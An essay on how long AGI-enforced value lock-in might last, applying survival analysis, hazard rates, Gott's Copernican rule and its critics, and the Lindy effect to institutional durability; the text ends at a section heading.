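# How Long Would Locked-in Values Last? Estimating Durability Without a Reference Class

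## Locked-in values and how lifetimes are measured

Value lock-in is a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it for a very long time. Discussions of it usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches a typical case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. A power that dominates the world settles on a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It stores copies of that AGI in many places and can reload the original to check whether the working copies' goals have changed. How long would such an institution last, and how could anyone know?

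We usually estimate how long something will last from how long similar things have lasted, but nothing similar enough to locked-in values has existed. Even so, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), are especially confident that people with AGI could build a civilisation on Earth that stays stable for millions of years. They also think one that stays stable for a trillion years, about seventy times the present age of the universe, is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation interferes, though their more cautious figure is "at least 20%".

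### What "locked in" means

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction meets this definition, and so would independent groups scattering into space in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again afterwards. In global value lock-in, many different values might win out among powerful actors before a certain time, but after it all those actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to leave it. A lock-in can eventually end, for example when humanity's descendants meet aliens after a billion years, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

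The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently. In *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) defines it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change", and describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because an AI designed to dislike a certain change may be fully able to make it but never do so, and whether the change is then "possible" depends on which options one ascribes to the AI. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback. It treats a ruler who rashly freezes a first guess about the good society in the same way as a people who have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds, though they remain open to it.

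MacAskill shares the worry about impossibility, because in the cases that matter most, the people in power could change their views but don't. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, but finds no sharp line in it, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. One of his examples is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence, which might matter to the far future even if the system of government later changed dramatically.

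That example fits path-dependence well, but it is awkward for measuring a lifetime because no single arrangement has to start, continue and stop. Estimating duration requires a state that can end and whose durability is still open. Value lock-in is long-lasting by definition, so an institution that loses its values after three centuries was probably only an attempt at lock-in. The lifetime to estimate is therefore that of an institution built to lock in values, whether or not it succeeds.

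### Duration apart from feasibility and likelihood

Discussions of lock-in often conflate three questions: whether a very long-lived institution is feasible, whether anyone will build one, and how long it would last once built. The methods for estimating lifetimes apply to the third question, which cannot be answered by showing that such an institution is feasible or likely to be built.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is feasible. It argues that AGI would remove many of the causes that have ended past regimes, given enough investment and the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. The claim is that some achievable design would last. A reader could accept this and still expect the first real attempt to be badly executed and fail within fifty years.

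Finnveden and colleagues briefly discuss whether anyone would try to lock in values. They note that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that many groups might agree to rule out certain weapons for good. They think reaching agreement among rival powers would be a much larger obstacle than cost. They also argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it should be expected to enter one over a long enough period. This is a reason to expect a lock-in to begin at some point, but it leaves open how long the stable state would last, beyond the assumption that it is stable.

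*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the value of any feature of the world into its significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency, which is how far that value depends on a particular decision or event, is separate. For a locked-in institution, the relevant quantity is persistence.

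How long values persist is different from how much influence they have. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sets out a sceptical view called "Weak Attractors", on which people may be able to make a good state of the world more probable a century from now and yet barely change its probability in a million or a billion years. On this view, the difference between the state's probability at time t if people choose one option and its probability if they choose another fades over time. That difference could be close to zero even for an institution that lasted a million years, if the same values would have prevailed without it. An institution that fell after a century could still have set events on a course they would not otherwise have taken.

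### What counts as an end

Even when duration is considered separately, the answer depends on whether one is timing a regime, its laws, or the values acted on in practice. In the example of the constitution and its AGI, a rival could overthrow the regime, or the regime could survive but amend its laws. The regime and its laws could also both stay in place while the AGIs that interpret the laws come to act on other values. This is value drift, a gradual change in the values an agent or institution acts on.

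In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, "and yet their values often greatly change". Software is also immortal in principle, and it keeps changing. We therefore cannot infer that an organisation's values will last just because the organisation cannot die. Hanson's objection is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues, who propose specific checks against drift rather than relying on immortality alone.

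Values can also outlast their original wording. By the strictest test, which requires the text to stay unaltered, the US Constitution lasted less than three years, from 1789 until its first ten amendments in 1791. MacAskill counts its liberal values as having persisted to the present in a modified but recognisable form. He cares more about the survival of values than about that of any individual or regime, and he includes values that contain a method for revising them. A vote to change a law ends an institution built to preserve that particular law, but it is normal operation for one whose purpose is that people decide things by vote.

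Global value lock-in, by definition, ends when any powerful actor adopts values outside the permitted subset. How long it lasts therefore depends partly on how wide that subset is. A lock-in that permits any broadly democratic values will outlast one that permits only a particular electoral code, almost regardless of the technology. An estimate of duration is hard to interpret if it doesn't state how wide the subset is.

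### Survival functions and hazard rates

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes. Its basic object is the survival function, S(t), the probability that a thing is still in existence at age t. Its other main tool is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the thing ends, given that it has lasted until then. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the link between them: survival falls exponentially with the total hazard that has accumulated so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the total after t years is λt, and

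S(t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose an institution has a constant hazard rate, λ, of 1% a year. Its chance of lasting a century is e^(−1), or 37%. Its median lifetime, the age it has an even chance of reaching, is 0.693/λ, or about 69 years. Its mean lifetime, the average over many such institutions, is 1/λ, or 100 years. (NIST, the US standards institute, lists the formulas in *Exponential*, a page of its engineering handbook.) Because the hazard rate is constant, the median remaining lifetime is the same at any age, as Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If this institution reached its five-hundredth year, it would still have an even chance of lasting another 69 years.

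If different kinds of ending occur independently, their hazard rates add. If the 1% consists of 0.1% for overthrow and 0.9% for value drift, counting only overthrows gives a median lifetime of 693 years for the same institution.

The median and mean lifetime can be very different. Something with a 90% chance of ending after 100 years and a 10% chance of lasting a billion years has a median lifetime of 100 years and a mean of about 100 million. Some survival curves have a finite median and an infinite mean. The mean is therefore a poor guide to what will probably happen, though it may be the right figure for estimating how much is at stake.

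In practice nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose it is either 1% or 0.01% a year, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. That even split is the observer's prior, the probabilities assigned before considering the evidence. The institution then survives for a hundred years, which had a 37% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower. Bayes's rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence, so the lower rate's posterior probability, meaning its probability after the evidence, is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.37), or 73%.

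### How small the hazard must be

The same formula also gives the highest constant hazard rate at which values would have an even chance of lasting a given time. For a million years, that limit is 0.693 divided by a million, or about 7 in 10 million a year. For a trillion years, it is about 7 in 10 trillion a year.

An even chance is a low bar for something supposedly locked in, and Finnveden and colleagues write of "high probability". The table gives the largest constant annual hazard rate compatible with each combination of duration and probability.

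| Duration | Even chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

An institution with a constant annual risk of failure and a median lifetime of a million years has a 90% chance of lasting 152,000 years and a 99% chance of lasting 14,500. An annual risk that seems negligible over a human lifetime can make surviving a million years very unlikely. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is too low for anyone to verify by observation, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 22,000.

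A constant failure rate is an assumption. NIST recommends it for the long middle of a component's life, when neither early failures nor wear are a concern, but early failures are a serious concern for a new kind of institution. In general, the chance of survival depends on the accumulated hazard, which must be no more than 0.693 for at least an even chance, whether the goal is a million years or a trillion. A first century at 1% a year contributes 1.0, which exceeds that limit however safe later years are.

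The rate might also fall as the institution becomes established. MacAskill describes leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If every stage carried a 1% risk of failure, it would take 17 stages to pass a million years, with an 84% chance of surviving them all, and 37 stages to pass a trillion, with a 69% chance. These odds are generous because they assume that each stage secures another twice as long at no extra risk. MacAskill illustrates that pattern but doesn't show that real institutions would follow it. The shape of a hazard curve is easy to get wrong even where data exist. Ord proposed a constant hazard rate for AI agents working on long tasks in a 2025 paper, but has since withdrawn the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

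### Whose probability

Finnveden and colleagues call something "very stable" if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They want this probability to be more than a personal opinion, but full objectivity would be too much to ask for, so they use a "pseudo-objective" probability. This is the forecast of an observer who is far better informed than anyone alive and has seen the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours, but to whom some things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, are still random.

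In the example with two possible hazard rates, the well-informed observer would know the true rate. That observer would give the new institution a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if the rate is 0.01%, and practically no chance if it is 1%. Someone with the even prior has to average the two and arrives at 45%. The distinction lets one say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", where the 50% expresses the speaker's ignorance and "very stable" describes the institution. Similarly, the 20% for a trillion years is a degree of belief that stability on that scale is feasible, not the chance that an institution somebody actually builds will last that long.

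How much the imagined observer knows is rather vague, and it can affect the probability. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt a lock-in over billions of years. For the same institution, the pseudo-objective probability of lasting a trillion years may be close to 0 or close to 1 if the observer knows where the nearest alien civilisation is, but may be somewhere in the middle if the observer knows only how common such civilisations are.

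Ord makes a similar distinction using a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The chance that an atom decays in the next minute is a physical fact about the isotope, while the spread of possible half-lives reflects the observer's uncertainty. The longer the atom survives, the longer the observer has reason to expect it to continue surviving, though the atom itself hasn't changed. Likewise, the observer's confidence in the lower hazard rate rose from 50% to 73% during the first century of the institution in the example, but the institution became no sturdier.

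## Gott's argument from a random moment of observation

The observer with two possible hazard rates learned from a century of survival only because that observer started with a prior. For locked-in values, there is no record from which to derive one. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems not to need a prior. It gives the probability of any further lifetime from a thing's present age alone. Gott thought of the rule while visiting Berlin as a tourist in 1969. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) quotes Gott's account of the visit before criticizing his reasoning.

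The Berlin Wall was then eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's history. That gave a 50% chance that he was there during the middle two quarters of that history. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three quarters remained, so its future was three times as long as its past, or 24 years. If he was at the end of it, the future was a third as long as the past, or 2 years and 8 months. Gott told a friend that there was an even chance of the Wall's remaining life falling between those two figures, and it came down 20 years later.

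The general version takes one more step. Let T be a thing's total lifetime and A its age when somebody observes it. If the observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, the fraction A/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least Y times its present age longer exactly when T is at least (1 + Y)A, which is to say when A/T is at most 1/(1 + Y). The chance of that is 1/(1 + Y), so

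P(remaining lifetime ≥ Y × A) = 1/(1 + Y).

Gott's rule gives anything an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 1 in 10 chance of lasting at least nine times as long again. For a 95% interval, Gott excludes the first and last fortieth of the lifetime, which leaves a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. When he published the argument in 1993, he took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and predicted with 95% confidence that the species would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott says this is close to the range of 50,000 to 7.4 million years that he gets from the lifetimes of mammal species.

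Gott's rule gives a hundred-year-old institution about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another million years. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a far smaller probability, with more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point. Using Gott's rule for locked-in values means relying on it for durations that are very large multiples of any age yet observed.

The rule has four premises:

- The moment of observation is like a random draw from the thing's whole lifetime.
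- From a distribution for the age, given the lifetime, one may infer a distribution for the lifetime, given the age.
- The observer knows nothing about how long such things tend to last.
- The thing will end.

### Random by which clock

Gott admits that some moments of observation are not random, such as a wedding, which guests attend to see a marriage begin. Even when nobody chose the moment for its place in the history of the thing observed, we have to specify how time is measured before we can treat the moment as a random draw.

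The philosopher Nick Bostrom shows that Gott's rule gives very different results when applied to births instead of years. Because the human population has grown, most people who have ever lived were born late in the history of the species so far, so a random person does not live at a random date. Bostrom (2002) therefore applies the rule to births in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. About 60 billion people have been born, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births. If the population settled at 12 billion people who each lived 80 years, humanity would have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years. Applying the rule to calendar years gives a 0.6% chance. Choosing what to count would be even harder for an institution run by AGI, since the number of copies at work could multiply within a few years.

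In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), the philosopher Elliott Sober treats random sampling as a factual claim with testable consequences. If it held for the Soviet Union, which was about 50 years old in 1969, then roughly one in forty repressive regimes of that age should last more than 1,950 more years. Sober bets that far fewer do. The premise also implies that older species should generally outlast younger ones, but the biologist Leigh Van Valen found evidence that a genus or family's chance of dying out does not change with age. Gott suggests using the rule when we have no data, but Sober replies that we should go and collect some.

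### The missing prior

In one of Caves's examples, a timer releases poison gas 30 minutes after somebody sets it. A prisoner who knows this wakes to see that 20 minutes have passed, so exactly 10 minutes remain. Gott's rule instead gives a two-thirds chance of at least another 10 minutes, and a 95% interval that runs up to 13 hours.

This extreme example makes the faulty inference easy to see. If the lifetime is fixed at 30 minutes and the observer arrives at random, every age from 0 to 30 minutes is equally likely. That gives the probability of an age given the lifetime, but Gott predicts the lifetime given the age, which requires Bayes's rule and a prior over lifetimes. P. Buch made this objection in a letter to *Nature* in 1994.

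The prior w(T) is the weight given to a lifetime of T before the observer learns anything. Under random sampling, a thing with lifetime T is equally likely to be seen at any age up to T, so the probability density at each of those ages is 1/T. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by this density, so each lifetime longer than the observed age A gets a weight proportional to w(T)/T, and shorter lifetimes get zero weight. Buch showed that this reproduces Gott's rule if w(T) = 1/T. The posterior density is then A/T², and the probability that the lifetime exceeds (1 + Y)A is 1/(1 + Y).

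Buch thought this made the rule unreasonable, because the area under 1/T is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Gott accepted the derivation but defended the prior, on the grounds that the forecast uses the posterior, which is a proper distribution once the observer knows the age. Caves thinks Gott is right on this point. The 1/T prior, which statisticians name after Harold Jeffreys, gives the same weight to lifetimes of 1 to 10 years as to lifetimes of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. It is scale-free, meaning that it treats no length of time as more typical than any other. Jeffreys had used it to estimate the number of trams in a town where a traveller sees one numbered 100. If the trams are numbered consecutively from 1, the prior gives an even chance that the town has 200 or more.

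### What changes once the age is known

Caves also objects that Gott's and Buch's calculations both treat the age as evenly spread over the lifetime, which assumes that the observer arrived during that lifetime. A moment picked at random from all of history would probably fall before the thing began or after it ended. Finding it in progress is therefore evidence that it is long-lived, and the weight of each possible lifetime T should rise in proportion to T. Learning the age A then brings in the factor of 1/T from Buch's calculation. The two factors cancel, leaving the original prior with the lifetimes shorter than A removed.

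Suppose that walls are built at a steady rate, and that half last exactly 10 years and half exactly 100. A traveller who comes across a wall of unknown age should be 91% confident that it is the durable kind, because at any moment ten times as many of those are standing. If a plaque then shows that the wall is five years old, the traveller's confidence should fall to 50%, because five-year-old walls of the two kinds are equally common. If the plaque instead shows that the wall is 20 years old, it will certainly last another 80 years, but Gott's rule gives a 20% chance that it will last at least that long.

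A later and simpler paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), explains what is left of Gott's idea. Caves gives the name "temporal Copernican principle" to the underlying assumption that an observation does not occur at a special time. It follows that in a large group of things in progress whose ages the observer doesn't know, about half are in the first half of their lives. This is true whatever the distribution of lifetimes, but it is no use for prediction. A fan at a baseball game can say that about half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a 60-year-old in the next seat has an even chance of living to 120. Gott's reasoning about the four quarters would have been faultless if he had not known when the Berlin Wall went up. But he knew that it had gone up eight years earlier, so he was observing it at a particular point in its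 history.

Caves concludes that both derivations of Gott's rule fail, but not that the rule is always wrong. Even if an observation only removes lifetimes shorter than the present age, the prior w(T) = 1/T², rather than 1/T, yields the rule. With this prior, the survival function is proportional to 1/t, so the chance of surviving from age A to age (1 + Y)A is 1/(1 + Y). The hazard rate at age t is 1/t, which is 1% a year at age 100, 0.1% at age 1,000 and one in a million at age one million. Caves shows that scaling past and future by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged only under this prior, which therefore suits things with no identifiable time scale. For those, he calls Gott's rule "your best bet".

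Caves and Gott's defenders disagree less than their different exponents suggest. Finding a thing in progress multiplies the weight of each lifetime by T, so a 1/T² prior for all the things of a kind that ever exist is the same as a 1/T prior for the ones that exist now. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Gott on this ground in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They see nothing in his argument that requires his prior to cover past and future cases, so it may already allow for observers being more likely to come across long-lived things. Gott replies similarly, and adds that he uses the 1/T prior because he doesn't know the time scale, not because he thinks there is none.

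Both sides therefore agree that the rule holds for someone with no information about time scales, though Caves doesn't accept that its original derivation gives any reason to use it. The rule's practical relevance depends on how often people have no such information.

### Ignorance about time scales

Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to Geyser Intergalactic Park who has no idea how long its geysers erupt. A stopwatch beside each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. In Gott's retelling, one has been going for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. It would be no great surprise if the first stopped while the visitor stood there, but it would be remarkable to arrive just in time for the end of the second. It seems reasonable to expect the older geyser to last longer, although the stopwatches are the only evidence.

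They take the exact form of the prior from an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose the visitor misread the first stopwatch and it really shows 10 years. Someone with no information about time scales should keep every number in the forecast and change "minutes" to "years". The forecast should also be the same whether the visitor arrives on a Monday or a Tuesday. Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior satisfies both requirements. Sober reports an objection from S. Goodman that someone ignorant of the number of years is equally ignorant of its square or its square root, and an even spread over each of these gives a different forecast. The 1/T prior partly answers this objection because it keeps its form under powers and roots.

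Monton and Kierland also use the geyser example to argue against Sober. Someone who refused to make any forecast without data would have to be equally unsurprised whichever geyser stopped. They don't consider this irrational, but very few people could maintain that attitude. Data may also be unavailable, or may arrive only after a decision is due.

Sober would presumably reply that real cases are not like the park, and defenders Monton and Kierland concede much of this. They call Jaynes's result beautiful but say it doesn't typically apply in practice. For example, the Sun has a finite life, which arguably limits how long any process on Earth can last. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, but not by as much as Gott's rule predicts, because we know roughly how long marriages and people last. Older adults can expect fewer remaining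 years than younger ones. Gott accepts that the rule doesn't apply to radioactive decay at a known rate, where an atom's age is irrelevant.

Gott also accepts that records of past cases, where they exist, give narrower intervals. On 27 May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's rule predicted with 95% confidence that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. The lengths of earlier presidencies narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. The constitutional limit of two terms, together with past rates of death, resignation and re-election, narrowed it again to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

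Caves points to two time scales for political institutions, a generation (about 30 years) and a human lifetime, because loyalty to an institution and the people who manage it change over such periods. This is a good reason not to apply Gott's rule to the Soviet Union. It is a weaker reason for a constitution enforced by an AGI, because replacing mortal staff with something that can be copied and reloaded is meant to remove that turnover. Even so, someone assessing such an institution would know much more than the visitor to the geysers. They could find out how long its hardware lasts, how often it has to replace its software and how long the Sun will keep shining. These are all time scales, and once an observer has identified one that matters, neither Caves nor Monton and Kierland would recommend Gott's exact formula.

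### Must it end?

Bradley Monton and Sherri Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott has no right to assume that the human race won't last forever. His formula does rule out lasting forever, for the human race or anything else, because 1/(1 + Y) goes to zero as Y grows.

Gott answers with the example of *Cats*, a musical advertised as running "now and forever". If it did run forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live more than a trillion years from now and would see a show almost as old as the universe. The audiences of 1993, who saw a far younger show, would therefore be very special. This answer again assumes a random draw, so it won't persuade anyone who already doubted that assumption.

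Under Caves's way of updating, the assumption makes a large difference. Suppose an institution has a 1% chance of being permanent, and that otherwise its chance of surviving at least t years is 1/t, for any t of 1 or more. The chance that it is not permanent but survives to age 100 is just under 1%, while the chance that it is permanent is 1%. An observer who finds it still standing at 100 should therefore think the two possibilities about equally likely. The arithmetic is almost the same if "permanent" means lasting a trillion years. Such permanence is the possibility at issue for locked-in values, and Gott's rule excludes it from the start.

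Monton changed his mind, writing in a note added in 2005 that he now thought Gott's argument was mostly right when no other information is available. His paper with Kierland followed.

### Two plays at once

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) argues in *Against the Copernicans* that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose one play has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. Gott's rule gives the newer play an even chance of still running ten weeks from now. The period during which both plays have been running is also ten weeks old, so it too has an even chance of lasting another ten. But if the newer play is exactly as likely to be running then as both plays are, the older play must still be running whenever the newer one is. We have apparently learned from the two ages alone that the older play cannot close first.

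Commenters on Weatherson's post replied that the joint run depends on the two separate runs, so it cannot have the same prior as either. They are right, and this saves the rule from contradiction. But anyone using the rule must then decide which things get the scale-free prior, and they can't decide that from the things' ages.

This difficulty applies to locked-in values, whose survival may depend on a regime, its laws and the way AGIs interpret those laws. If all three date from the same founding, then after a century Gott's rule gives each of them an even chance of lasting another century. It also gives the combination an even chance, which is possible only if it is certain that either all three survive the next century or all three fail during it. If their survival were independent, the chance that all three lasted would be one in eight.

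### Plays, leaders and a scientific journal

Gott has tested his rule on real cases. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, he telephoned the theatres showing 44 plays and musicals on and off Broadway to ask how long each show had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. *Marisol* had run for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Ord reports that by 2016 the rule had been right in 42 out of 42 cases. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the paper appeared. Assuming that none of those still in office would serve past the age of 100, the formula was right for 295, wrong for 17 and undecided for one, a success rate of 94.55%.

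We should expect roughly these results even if Caves is right, because in a large group chosen without regard to age, about 95% of the members will be in the middle 95% of their lives, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. Sober also considers such tests weak. He compares them to checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether it gives between 1 and 99 heads in a hundred tosses.

An anonymous referee of Sober's paper did a sharper test. The referee took the 38 plays that had closed by the start of 2002, divided each run into twenty equal parts, and counted how often Gott's date in 1993 fell into each part. No part had more than four plays, and the date fell in the first half of the run for 20 plays and in the second half for 18. The random-draw premise therefore did well for Broadway, but the count doesn't show whether a play that has already run for ten years has an even chance of running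 for another ten.

Caves explains how the intervals can succeed while the forecasts are poor. *Nature* had been publishing for 123 years in 1993, so Gott's 95% interval for its future ran from 3.15 to 4,800 years. Almost anyone could have given a correct interval that wide. The rule's probabilities of long survival are much more informative, and Caves compares them with those from two other models. In one, an established journal has a constant hazard rate of one in 60 a year, which corresponds to a timescale of roughly a human lifetime. In the other, the hazard rate declines with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule.

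| Years of publication after 1993 | Gott's rule | Slowly declining hazard | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 123 | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| More than 492 | 20% | 3% | 0.03% |
| More than 1,107 | 10% | 0.2% | 1 in 100 million |

The models' estimates of *Nature*'s chance of survival differ by a factor of four for the next 123 years and by a factor of ten million for the next 1,107. But if the constant hazard rate were correct, *Nature*'s lifetime would still have a 94.9% chance of falling within Gott's interval. Nearly all of the remaining 5.1% is the chance of closing within the first 3.15 years, whereas Gott's rule puts 2.5% there and 2.5% beyond 4,800 years. Because the two models imply almost the same success rate, a long run of successes with 95% intervals would provide very little evidence for one over the other. Gott's rule gives *Nature* about a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving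 another million years, and both of the other models give it practically none. None of Gott's tests involved durations anywhere near that long.

### Six old dogs

To find out whether Gott believed his forecasts for individual cases, Caves offered him a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, had the list notarised, and picked out the six dogs that were more than ten years old. He offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott's expected gain was $3,000 and his chance of losing money overall was 7 in 64.

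Gott refused, saying that Caves had picked his sample unfairly and that he didn't "do bets" (James Glanz, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, *The New York Times*, 2000). Caves rang the owners in 2008 and learned that all six dogs had died, so he would have won every bet.

In 2007 Gott objected to the sample, arguing that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition and that his 95% formula would turn out right for at least 22 of the full 24. He is probably correct about the full group. But in the same passage he writes that the formula should work for the reader's own dog, and the reader presumably knows how old it is. An owner with a 12-year-old dog wants a forecast for a dog of that age, and knowing that the errors will balance out over a group that includes puppies doesn't help. Someone assessing a particular regime likewise needs a forecast for a regime of that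 age.

### Calibration and accuracy

Ord shows what is right about Gott's reasoning and what is missing from it. He takes the rule's simplest forecast, that a thing will last as long again as it already has, and proves that this forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the distribution of lifetimes.

To prove this, we can draw each person's life as a horizontal bar from birth to death and make the forecast once for every year. Before the midpoint the forecast is too low, because more time remains than has passed, and after the midpoint it is too high. Each half contains the same number of forecasts, so the forecast is too low as often as it is too high. Since this is true of every bar, it is true of any collection of them, long or short. Gott found something similar for his intervals. He calculated from actuarial tables that the 95% prediction should hold for 96% of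 the people alive in 1993, even though people plainly don't become more durable with age.

A forecast of this kind is well calibrated, meaning that its estimates are too high and too low as often as stated, but it can still be far off. In a population where everyone dies at exactly 80, it predicts another 10 years for a 10-year-old and another 70 for a 70-year-old, and is wrong by 60 years both times. Its average error over a whole life is 40 years, whereas someone who knew the lifespan would make no error. The forecast is also calibrated only across all ages together, since it is too low for every 10-year-old and too high for every 70-year-old.

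If the distribution of lifetimes is known, the forecast with the smallest average error is the median remaining lifetime at the thing's present age. Ord shows that this median equals the present age, at every age, only if the probability of lasting past age t is proportional to 1/t. Caves derived the same curve from the 1/T² prior. Where this curve applies, things that have lasted longer have longer expected futures, which is known as the Lindy effect, and the forecast "as long again" is accurate as well as calibrated.

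## The Lindy effect and what produces it

Under Gott's rule, a long past suggests a long future because the observer knows nothing else. People who invoke the Lindy effect usually make the stronger claim that for some kinds of things, such as books or technologies, a long past really is a sign of a long future. If this were true of institutions built to lock in values, each century that one of them survived would improve its chances of surviving the next. Whether it is true depends on which of several quite different processes produces the effect.

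### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss each other's careers. Albert Goldman reported in *The New Republic* in 1964 that they believed the more exposure a television comedian had, the sooner the career would end. A comedian with a weekly show would soon run out of material, while one who did only occasional specials might go on into old age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that however long a person's collected works already are, they will "on the average continue for an equal additional amount". The comedians' belief was nearly the opposite, because it treated a career as a fixed stock that every appearance depletes, and Ord doubts that they had Mandelbrot's principle in mind.

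The writer Nassim Taleb extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) from careers to everything "nonperishable", meaning things with no natural upper limit to their lifespan. Taleb expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more, he then expects another fifty.

These claims differ in strength. The broad claim is that expected remaining life grows with age, which is true whenever the hazard rate keeps falling. It would hold for an institution whose expected remaining life rose from 50 years to 51 over its first thousand years. The narrow claims are that remaining life equals present age, either on average, as Mandelbrot claimed, or at the median. Taleb's example of the book illustrates a narrow claim, but Ord points to a footnote in which Taleb officially adopts the broad one.

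### Why the mean and the median clash

Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, connects the effect to Pareto's law, a formula better known for describing how unequally people share wealth. A short calculation shows where the connection comes from. At age t, the mean remaining lifetime is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). If it always equals p times the age, that area is p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = pS(t) + ptS′(t), and since the hazard rate is −S′(t)/S(t),

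hazard rate at age t = (1 + 1/p)/t.

If the hazard rate is α/t for some fixed exponent α, lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, and something of age A reaches age t with probability (A/t)^α. The mean remaining lifetime equals the age when α = 2. The median remaining lifetime equals the age when α = 1, which gives the same survival curve as Gott's rule.

The same things cannot have both exponents. With an exponent of 2, half of all hundred-year-old things end within another 41 years, but a minority of very durable ones raise the average remaining life to 100 years. With an exponent of 1, half last at least another hundred years, and very durable ones are common enough to make the average infinite. The table shows what each exponent implies for a hundred-year-old institution, and includes an exponent of 1/2, which one of the mechanisms below produces.

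| Exponent | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of another million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 years | 100 years | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | 100 years | infinite | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 300 years | infinite | 1 in 100 |

Knowing that the Lindy effect holds is therefore not enough to make a forecast on the scale of lock-in, since moving from one row to the next changes the last column by a factor of a hundred or ten thousand. Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, a mathematical appendix to *Antifragile*, adopts an exponent of 2 "as is reasonable" without arguing for it. Ord is wary of using any of these curves for extreme percentiles. The effect may hold only over a limited range of ages, and an unmodelled process may cut off the longest lifetimes.

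The median claim alone doesn't require lifetimes to follow a Pareto distribution. Lillo (2005) notes in *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties* that the mean remaining lifetime at every age determines the whole distribution, but the median does not. For example, an institution could face slightly more danger between the ages of 100 and 120, 200 and 240, 400 and 480, and so on. If this pattern repeats with every doubling of age, the median remaining lifetime can still equal the age throughout. Gott's rule does require a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, because it sets every percentile, not only the median.

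### Growing sturdier under stress

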